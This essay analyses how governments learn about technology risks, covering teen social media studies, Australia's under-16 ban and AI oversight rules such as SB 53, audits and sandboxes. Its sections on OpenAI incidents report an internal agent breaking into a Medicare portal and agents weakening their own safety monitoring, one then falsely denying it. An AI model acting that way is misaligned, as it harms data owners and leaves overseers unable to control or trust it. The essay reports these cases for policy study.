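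The dollar figures come from hypothetical or small-scale choices about a single month, so they are a poor guide to the effect of permanently abolishing a platform. But they show that a small gain from leaving alone doesn't rule out a much larger gain from leaving together. The college study partly captures these group effects, because Facebook reached a whole campus at once. Its estimate is close to that of the first deactivation trial, but the populations and products differ too much for this to show that group effects are unimportant.

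### Why learning was slow

Hardly anybody collected the right data at the start. National surveys had asked teenagers about their mood for decades, but they mostly added questions about social media after it had spread. Researchers could see the average change over time but not which teenagers had changed their habits first. The college study was possible because a health survey happened to be running already.

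The products also changed faster than researchers could study them. In 2005 Facebook users looked at the pages of fellow students, while TikTok users today watch strangers' videos selected by software. A careful study takes years, and by then the company may have replaced the feature being studied.

The pool of non-users available for comparison then shrank. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that more than 90 percent of 13- to 18-year-olds in England and Australia use social media, as do up to 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds in the United States. By the formula used earlier for chatbots at work, a study needs more than five times as many people when 95 percent use a product as when half do. Even with a sample that large, the 5 percent who don't use social media are unusual. Their parents may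 be stricter or their families poorer, and either could affect their mental health.

Companies held much of the rest of the evidence, including records of what each teenager saw and for how long. Outsiders needed the companies' consent to see this data, and companies sometimes withdrew it. Twitter stopped giving researchers free access to its data in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, though not how those posts affected a teenager's mood.

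### What Meta's own research found

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and the US authorities thousands of internal documents. In one presentation, Facebook's researchers reported that 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The company replied that the figure covered only girls with such concerns, and that on most other problems more teenagers thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Both sides relied on teenagers' own opinions about what had caused their feelings, which are weak evidence of cause.

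Court filings made public in November 2025, in a lawsuit by US school districts and others, describe a stronger study. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta's researchers found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filings, Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, since participants' expectations could have affected their answers.

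That objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the deactivation trials that academics published. By 2020 one of those trials had already found an effect in the same direction, so Mercury would have done little to change estimates of the effect. It would have mattered more to a legislator hearing from the company that nobody could show harm.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. That same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about children's safety. The Los Angeles verdict concerns one person's injury, so it is weak evidence about the average teenager. The lawsuits were more useful for forcing disclosure, because they made internal documents public and made executives answer questions under oath. But people can sue for damages only after somebody has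 been hurt, so a government that relies on lawsuits for its evidence will get it late.

### Australia's minimum age

Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Children can still watch public material without logging in. Unlike a trial on individuals, the law could in principle free a whole class of children from the trap at once.

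The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is following a group of families to see how the law affects them. The table gives results from its report *Early days, early insights* (2026) for the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, just before the law took effect and about three months after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
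| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Sleep, self-esteem and well-being did not change. These results are almost no evidence about whether social media harms children, because so few children stopped using it. If stopping improves a child's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, as in the first deactivation trial, and 4.4 percent of children stop, the average rises by 0.004 standard deviations. The smallest change in average scores that the regulator reported as statistically significant was more than 20 times as large.

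The change in children's beliefs about their friends may matter more, since the kind of trap Bursztyn and co-authors describe weakens when fewer people feel left out. But publicity about the law could have changed those beliefs without changing anyone's behavior. The increase in unaware parents is a possible harm, because a child who hides an account may also hide a problem that starts there.

Platforms reported that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so the survey suggests that roughly 200,000 fewer of them had an account. Many of the 4.7 million accounts were probably duplicates or dormant, and some children opened new ones. Anyone who had only the companies' count would have thought the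 law was working well.

Half of the children who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The eSafety Commissioner had already criticised the age checks in March, in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Some platforms let children repeat the same check until it classed them as 16 or older.

Barnes and colleagues surveyed 408 adolescents before and after the law took effect and looked for a sudden difference in social media use between those just under 16 and those just over. This design, regression discontinuity, assumes the two groups are otherwise alike. They detected no difference, and more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms.

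In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward takes the study's findings as a sign that a simple ban is ineffective. The study cannot support such a firm conclusion. Barnes and colleagues had planned for 450 participants, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a 10-point drop caused by the law. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. That difference may reflect the law, chance or older teenagers using social media more each year.

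Like the deactivation trials, the design also misses effects shared by both groups. People just under and just over 16 often sit in the same classroom, so if the law makes social media less important to the whole class, both groups change.

### How Australia plans to find out more

The regulator recruited 4,121 children before the law began and will survey them until late 2027. It will also link their answers to school test results and medical records, with their families' consent, and software will record how some of the children use their phones. This is a better start than anyone made when social media was introduced, but it came two decades late, and the children in the baseline survey had already grown up with social media.

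The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges weaknesses in its design. The law applies to the whole country, so there is no comparison group. The evaluators will therefore compare children who comply with those who do not, but children who give up their accounts may also have more watchful parents or less interest in social media. The phone software does not record use of restricted platforms in a web browser, so a child who moves from the app to the browser would seem to have stopped using the platform.

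The evaluators also expect about half of the sample to drop out at each survey, which would leave about 500 of the original 4,121 children after three more rounds. Some benefits may take 5 to 10 years to appear, but the study lasts two. The regulator expects to learn whether the results are consistent with the law having helped, but not to prove that it did.

A phased introduction could have avoided part of this problem. If the law had begun in randomly chosen regions a year before the others, evaluators could have compared regions, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges. Children have friends in other regions, and platforms would have had to check users' locations as well as their ages. Even so, a phased introduction would have been the best chance to measure the effect of many children leaving social media at the same time.

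Australia has at least learned about enforcement, which it could not have done by waiting. In June the government proposed to double the maximum fine and to let the regulator compel companies to show what they have done to keep children off their platforms, according to Reuters' *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms* (2026). MLex (2026) reports that in August the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that enforcement action was likely and that the law aims at long-term cultural change.

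The law may not last long enough to show such a change, because the High Court could strike it down. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the court began hearing two constitutional challenges on November 3, one from a rights group and one from the online forum Reddit.

### Did waiting let harm spread?

Supporters of earlier action can point out that paediatricians warned about social media in 2011, when governments could still have studied children who did not use it. A legislature that decided in 2006 to wait ten years would have had neither the college study nor the large deactivation trials by 2016. By then teenagers depended on social media products to keep up with their friends, so the products had become harder to withdraw.

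They also answer the objection that the effects are small. Suppose 10 percent of teenagers have symptoms severe enough to need treatment, and social media worsens everyone's mental health by 0.09 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a normal distribution, the share needing treatment rises to about 11.7 percent. Among 10 million teenagers, that is about 170,000 more needing treatment, although the average teenager would hardly notice a difference.

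People who oppose strict rules can accept this arithmetic but reject the figure of 0.09 it starts from, which comes mostly from adults. Nobody has shown that it applies to children or that it lasts. Doctors have also become more willing to look for depression, which may account for part of the recorded rise. An average effect on mood can miss social media's benefits, such as contact for isolated teenagers. A ban may fail to keep children away while teaching them to hide what they do. Renee Jones, whose son was originally a plaintiff in the Australian case, fears social media's effects but told reporters that a ban would leave young people ignorant of its dangers.

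The evidence fits a modest average harm to young adults fairly well. It doesn't show how much a 13-year-old would gain from quitting social media if all their friends quit too, which matters most for setting a minimum age. On such evidence, a legislature could reasonably have declined to ban teenagers from social media in 2011. The decision not to collect better evidence is harder to defend, since baseline surveys and access to company data would have been useful whichever side turned out to be right.

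### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI companions and study assistants are the AI products most like social media. They may gradually change children's habits and relationships, and the companies that develop them revise them often and hold the records of their chats with children. Some uses could also become collective traps. A student who gives up AI while classmates keep using it may get worse marks, even if the whole class would learn more without it. A trial that took AI away from one student would mainly measure that student's lost marks.

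Researchers can still collect some of the data on AI that they lacked for social media. Children in the Australian survey already report how often they use AI chatbots and companions, and their reported use did not change after the law began. Their answers could be an early baseline if the regulator keeps asking and enough families stay in the study.

The comparison is too pessimistic for many other uses of AI. Some faults appear within weeks, and laboratory tests can find some dangers before release, whereas Facebook could not have tested in a laboratory what happens when a whole campus joins. Many people also use AI alone, so a trial on individuals will often measure the effects that matter.

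The comparison with social media is too optimistic for the most severe AI risks. Social media affected so many people that researchers could eventually measure the average effect, whatever its size, and governments still had time to respond. An AI catastrophe might happen before researchers had enough data to measure the risk or governments had time to act.

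## What developers learn and what regulators see

AI developers usually learn about their products before anyone else does, as Meta did with its research on Facebook. They test a model before releasing it, and afterwards they hold the records of what users asked for, what the model did and how often it failed. This is private learning, and it becomes public learning only when regulators and outside researchers can see the evidence too.

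In the two-period example, waiting was slightly worse than even a permanent rule if developers usually learned the truth but the regulator rarely saw it.

### What a developer gains by keeping evidence back

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Details of a dangerous ability can help criminals, and details of how a company trained a model can help its rivals. But a company may also keep evidence of harm secret because it can bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules. Even a delay can be useful to the company, because it can then announce a fault and its remedy on the same day.

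In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it, as Casper and colleagues point out, so outsiders could not learn which technical or management decisions had caused it.

Selective publication is harder to notice than silence. In an earlier example, a clean result from a test that catches 80 percent of harmful models lowered the chance of harm from 25 to about 6 percent. Suppose the developer instead runs five such tests, all independent, and publishes one clean result without mentioning the rest. A harmful model has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of the five, so the published result lowers the chance of harm only to 18 percent. A regulator who does not know about the other tests will still put it at about 6 percent.

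In theory, a regulator can infer risk from a developer's silence. If the developer has an 80 percent chance of knowing whether its model is harmful and publishes only good news, a regulator that hears nothing should raise its estimate of the chance of harm from 25 to 62.5 percent. If the developer has only a 20 percent chance of knowing, the estimate should rise to just 29 percent, because the developer probably has nothing to report. Regulators seldom know how much a developer has found out, so requiring it to list the tests it has run can be useful even if the results stay secret.

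Competition may make regulators' information less reliable, according to a 2024 model by Callander and Li that Guerreiro and colleagues describe. In the model, established firms share some of the regulator's caution because both benefit from the status quo. New entrants have nothing to lose, so they push for approval whenever it benefits them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

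METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

Readers cannot easily judge between these figures, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if AI progress is dangerously fast, publishing the methods behind it could make it faster. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders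 cannot check whether it explains every redaction.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

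Anthropic's risk report, published in August, had a public and a private version. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

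The two versions are consistent, but a legislator who read only the public one would have missed how close the company thought it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

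METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in that report. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests. A company can therefore withhold a lot of evidence without redacting its report.

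### The breach of a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare portal, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

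Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released in November at a senator's request. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
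| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| About September 19 | The last of several central offices, including the prime minister's, learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI says it found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it delayed telling the agencies because it wanted to complete its investigation and give them a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long",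 as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

A shorter reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay, because such deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI discovered this one on August 12, an immediate report would have saved 29 of the 83 days. The other 54 days passed before the company knew, and only closer monitoring of its agents could have shortened that period.

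The government also lost time, because OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. To report an incident promptly, a company needs to know whom to tell, and the recipient needs to recognise the message as urgent.

### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI later published other cases. By October 16 it had described 19 in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most had therefore stayed private for more than three months. Four days later the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but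 that it had no satisfying explanation.

Such cases are useful because they show other developers what to look for, but they don't establish how often agents misbehave. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. The rate would be about one in 100 million if there were only 19 serious cases in two billion runs, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases it missed, or how many it found and chose not to publish.

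### A speed limit for a firm that knows more

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model, the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator and may know far more. The firm learns both by scaling up and by waiting, and the two can interact, since later information may change what an earlier test result means. The regulator does not know what the firm might learn, how fast it might learn, or exactly what its goals are.

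Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that guarantees society the most, whatever the firm knows and wants. They prove that an adaptive speed limit is such a rule. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence, then caps the firm at that pace. The firm may go slower without penalty, and the cap changes as the regulator learns.

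A one-step example with invented numbers shows why this works. A technology has a 25 percent chance of being harmful, and the firm can stop, go to half scale or go to full scale. If the technology is safe, half scale is worth 1.5 to society and full scale is worth 2. If it is harmful, half scale is worth −3.5 and full scale −10. On present evidence, society gains 0.25 on average at half scale and loses 1 at full scale, so the regulator caps the firm at half scale. The firm gets the same benefits as society but bears only a fifth of the harm, so it would choose full scale without a cap.

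| Who learns the truth before the firm scales up | Society's average gain without a cap | With a cap that follows the regulator's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −1 | 0.25 |
| Only the firm | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| The firm and the regulator | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No rule can guarantee society more than 0.25, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case the regulator can do no better than choose the pace itself. With the cap in place, the firm's private knowledge cannot leave society with less than 0.25. The firm can use that knowledge only to go slower, and a firm more willing to take risks than society slows down only when society would want it to. In the example, the firm abandons half scale if it thinks the chance of harm is above 68 percent, while society would want it to do so above 30 percent.

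Despite this guarantee, if the firm has privately learned that the technology is safe, the cap limits it to half scale with no benefit, and society would have been better off without the cap. The regulator cannot tell whether the firm has learned this. A rule that made the firm's evidence public would remove the loss, because the regulator could then lift the cap for a safe technology and ban a harmful one.

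The cap also does not make the firm act on its evidence as society would. If the firm privately comes to think the chance of harm is 50 percent, it will still go to half scale, even though society's expected loss at that scale is 1.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that the technology cannot be scaled back. Where a firm can easily withdraw a product, early use is a safer way to learn, as in Gans's model, and a cap has a larger downside. The result also assumes that the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. This is plausible when outsiders bear much of the harm, but a company that fears lawsuits over medical advice may be too cautious, and a cap will not speed it up.

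Finally, the regulator must be able to observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap. That would be difficult with systems like the agent in the Medicare case, which ran inside OpenAI. A regulator who watched only public releases would not have known it existed.

Koh and Sanguanmoo showed in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that a tax would be less dependable than a cap. In that earlier model, firms learn privately and have little incentive to report truthfully. If the feared harm is a rare disaster, each stretch without one may make the firm just optimistic enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Under a simple tax on development, the worst-case loss to society has no limit, whereas a cap stops the firm however optimistic it has become.

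Of the rules with the best worst case, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator will always have reason to follow, provided the technology has a finite number of possible scales. But the theorems don't determine where to set the limit for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, and how to monitor the limit, to democratic debate. In early June 2026, shortly before the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face, they suggested that the world might still be some distance from needing any policy action, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm.

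### Testing and liability

Guerreiro and colleagues examine when a developer would skip a test that society wants. In their model, the developer can release an algorithm to everyone immediately or try it first on a small group. Each user benefits but also imposes an uncertain harm on everybody, and the developer counts only its own share of that harm.

Suppose there are 99 households and one developer, and the algorithm is worth 100 to each user. Society wants a test if the expected harm from each user is more than 1 per person, because the total harm to all 100 people is then more than the user's benefit. The developer considers only its own share of the harm, so it wants a test only if that share is more than 100. If the expected harm per person is between 1 and 100, the developer releases the algorithm untested even though society wants a test.

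Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes would correct this, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a product earns 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing 1,000 in damage. With full liability, the expected payment is 100, so the developer keeps the product off the market. If liability is limited to the product's revenue, the expected payment is 5, so the developer releases it.

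The government could instead charge for the expected harm in advance, which works even when liability is limited. But when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk, the ideal tax is higher for developers who are too optimistic, so a developer saves money by pretending to be worried. Usually the problem is the reverse, and companies want to look confident. In either case, a regulator can't take a developer's stated opinion at face value.

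Guerreiro and colleagues therefore turn to a simpler policy, in which the regulator decides whether the developer must test the algorithm and, after the test, whether it may release it. For any given algorithm, this leads to the decisions society would want, but the developer may still build one that is too risky. The regulator could threaten to reject every design except the best one, but once the developer had spent money on another design, the regulator would want to approve it if it turned out to be useful.

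The policy also needs a regulator who sees the results. In the model, society as a whole learns from a test, not just the company that runs it. The history of Anthropic's risk reports suggests that a government could not count on learning what a company's tests found without a right to the underlying data.

### Reporting rules in California, New York and the EU

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended in June 2025 that developers publish more about how they test and secure their models, and that governments protect whistleblowers and collect reports of serious incidents. Bommasani and colleagues describe this approach as "trust but verify". California then passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The European Union had already placed duties on developers of general-purpose models in its AI Act.

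| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Threshold for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁶ operations in training and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California's | More than 10²⁵ operations, in most cases |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
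| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

The state laws will produce evidence only while they last, and the draft federal bill mentioned earlier would override them.

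A short reporting deadline does little if the law defines incidents narrowly. SB 53 covers theft or loss of control of a model if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

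OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured. If the law had covered the breach, a 15-day deadline counted from August 12 would have expired on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI's email. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on August 15. Under either law, the report would have gone to an American state, not to Australia. Governments that want to hear about breaches of their own systems need their own reporting rules or an agreement with the governments that receive the reports.

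The incident in which the agent weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then denied it comes closer to SB 53's definition. But the company is the first to judge whether such an incident raises the risk of a catastrophe, and only the company has the evidence.

Incident reports to California are confidential, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year from January 2027. The summaries should show whether companies report anything at all, but they may be too general to show which models fail or how often.

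SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Other employees who notice a problem have to rely on older, more general laws. Whistleblowers can reveal that a company is hiding evidence, which the company's own reports won't do. But they can't supply regular data, and a regulator hears from them only if they are willing to risk their careers.

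### Audits and access for researchers

An auditor can check a company's claims without publishing its secrets. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. METR's work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can find with good access, and that access alone does not make the findings public. The two organisations set the terms themselves, so Anthropic could decline to repeat the exercise.

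The EU goes further. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and to evaluate models itself or through independent experts it appoints. These powers would let officials see evidence like that behind METR's estimate even if the public could not, but it is too early to judge how well the powers work.

Outside researchers have weaker rights. Neither state law entitles a university to examine an unreleased model or a company's records of use. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, which would protect outside evaluators from legal action by a developer whose model they test in good faith. That would help evaluators find faults in released models, but not calculate how common the faults are, because only the developer knows how many times people have used the model.

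### The case for regulating first

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting will not close these gaps, because the evidence that reaches the public is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and everyone gives too little weight to harms that have not happened before. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

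They therefore propose 15 goals for early regulation, all concerning how developers work rather than what they may build. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, monitor use after release and report incidents. Regulators would receive the full documents, and the public would receive a redacted version. Courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors, so a developer that had taken fewer precautions would find it harder to claim it had followed normal practice.

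A February 2025 paper examined seven jurisdictions and found that only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents. Laws in California and New York have since adopted several of the paper's goals. A person who thinks AI is probably safe could support such rules as readily as one who fears a catastrophe, since both should want to know who is right.

One objection to these duties is the cost of complying with them. Casper and colleagues answer that if a registration threshold catches the wrong company, the company only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for registration alone, but complying with fifteen duties costs more, and a developer that works in several places may face different deadlines and definitions in each. The revenue threshold in SB 53 spares small firms most of this burden, but it also lets a small firm with a dangerous model avoid the strictest duties.

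Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what the public sees than what the regulator sees. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These requirements resemble the right METR kept in its agreement with Anthropic. Companies may still worry that officials will leak the material or later work for a rival.

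The security objection is harder to answer. An agency that collected every developer's dangerous test results and security plans would become an attractive target for hackers and foreign governments. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers document their security measures only in general terms. Regulators could also inspect the most sensitive material at the company without taking copies. This is safer, but it makes it harder to compare companies or recheck results later.

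Regulators may also learn very little from reports. In the two-period example, a reporting duty was worth up to 0.9 because it raised the regulator's chance of learning the truth from 0.2 to 0.8. If companies respond with vague documents that raise the chance only to 0.3, the duty is worth 0.15. Anthropic's February report shows that a long document can leave an expert reader unconvinced. A regulator would learn more from a few specific facts, such as which tests a developer ran, how many times people used the model and what counted as a failure. The regulator would also need staff who could tell a weak survey from a strong one.

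A badly designed reporting duty could reduce what companies learn, because a developer that must report every incident it discovers has a reason not to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search through billions of old runs, and a company that had never searched would have had nothing to report. A reporting rule therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor, with penalties for failing to monitor at least as large as the likely cost of what a search might reveal.

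## Regulatory sandboxes and pilot rules

Reporting and monitoring duties produce evidence only about products that companies already use or sell. A regulator can set up a sandbox to learn how a product that the law keeps off the market would perform, such as an AI model that writes prescriptions where only licensed clinicians may do so. In a sandbox, the regulator relaxes the law for a few firms for a limited time and supervises what they do.

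Sandboxes help less with AI risks that no law yet covers, because they work by relaxing existing rules. If developers aren't required to test their models for dangerous abilities, a regulator has no testing requirement to relax. To find out whether such a requirement would work, a government needs a pilot rule that imposes it on part of the market, like the rule on half the market in the two-period example.

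### From application to exit

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, and the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain how its sandbox works. A company first tells the office which state rule hinders it. If the product is medical, outside clinicians and a working group of the state's medical board review the proposal. Most applicants have to revise their plans several times. The agency that enforces the rule must then agree, and it signs the contract alongside the office.

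Each contract covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each. The company reports every month. In pilots where AI starts new treatments, the company must also report any critical failure or severe injury within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every case. All other laws still apply. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with the start-up Nolla Health for one such pilot, forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

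When a contract ends, the old rule applies again. Only the legislature or the agency can change it permanently. The office sends its findings and recommendations to the legislature each November.

### Helping firms and producing evidence

Governments set up sandboxes partly to help firms reach the market. A start-up learns what the regulator expects and can meanwhile serve customers it otherwise could not. Governments also want evidence about how the product affects people and whether the old rule is still needed, which Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox could not provide. Utah's office describes gathering evidence as the main reason for its agreements. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, also told Fortune (2026) that the state needs technology to bring down medical costs.

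A firm that wants to reach the market would like a short test on straightforward customers, but a regulator needs some difficult customers and a long follow-up to learn about risk. If the test ends with the firm withdrawing its product, the regulator may have learned more than it would have from a success, even though the firm has wasted a year.

### What each scheme measures and publishes

The table compares Utah's sandbox with three others. Texas opened its sandbox in January 2026 under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has run one for financial firms since 2016. In October 2025, the UK government proposed an "AI Growth Lab" that would extend sandboxes to other industries.

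| Scheme | What a firm gets | Time limit | What the firm must measure | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Guidance, and no fines under the Act if it follows an agreed plan in good faith | Set in the plan | Whatever the plan specifies | The authorities' annual reports, at least in summary; a firm's exit report only if the firm and the authority agree |
| Utah | Relief from a named state rule | 12 months, plus up to two extensions | Measures listed in its contract, reported monthly | The contract and an annual report to the legislature |
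| Texas | Relief from certain state rules | 36 months, unless the state extends it | Performance, steps to reduce risk, and feedback from users, reported quarterly | An annual report to the legislature on the whole programme |
| UK financial sandbox | Guidance, a restricted licence and sometimes a waiver | Usually about six months | Measures agreed with the regulator | The names of firms, but not routinely their results |

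None of the four routinely requires a comparison group. The AI Act's requirements mostly still apply inside an EU sandbox, so a test there shows how a firm can comply with them. A test in Utah can instead show what happens without a rule, because the state suspends it.

The AI Act originally gave every member state until August 2, 2026 to have a sandbox running. The EU published a law amending the Act in July 2026, described by the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Another law firm, Cooley, gives the new deadline as August 2, 2027. Authorities owe their first annual report a year after a sandbox opens. A country that opens one on the last permitted day need not report until August 2028, so lawmakers counting on its results might have to wait until then.

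The amendments also allow the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The priority is a reasonable way to help start-ups, but it makes the sandbox less likely to produce evidence about the most capable models, which come from large developers.

On December 4, 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for all types of regulatory sandboxes, including that governments should keep the administrative burden low (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, The Brussels Times, 2026). In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) interprets the European Commission's original, non-binding proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Measuring harm properly takes paperwork, so keeping the burden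 low may weaken the evidence that sandboxes produce.

### What studies of the UK sandbox counted

The UK's financial sandbox has run long enough for researchers to evaluate it. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Giulio Cornelli and co-authors compared firms already inside with others, which was possible because firms entered in successive groups. Entry raised the amount of capital a firm attracted by 15 percent and its probability of raising any by 50 percent. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive, and they filed more patents. The regulator's own 2017 review found that about 90 percent of firms in the first group continued towards a wider launch after testing.

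This is good evidence that the sandbox helped firms, but it provides almost no information about their customers. A lender can survive and attract investors while its borrowers fall into debt, and a study of this kind would not detect that unless it also followed the borrowers.

Investors may also have treated admission as a sign of the regulator's approval. Utah tried to prevent this in its contract with Nolla, which bans advertisements that imply the state's endorsement but allows factual statements. Nolla could therefore announce that its pilot was the first of its kind authorised by a US state regulator, and some patients will probably take that as an endorsement.

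### Policy experiments in China

For decades, China's central government has tried out policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) examined how much the government could have learned from these trials. Their database draws on 19,812 government documents and covers 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020.

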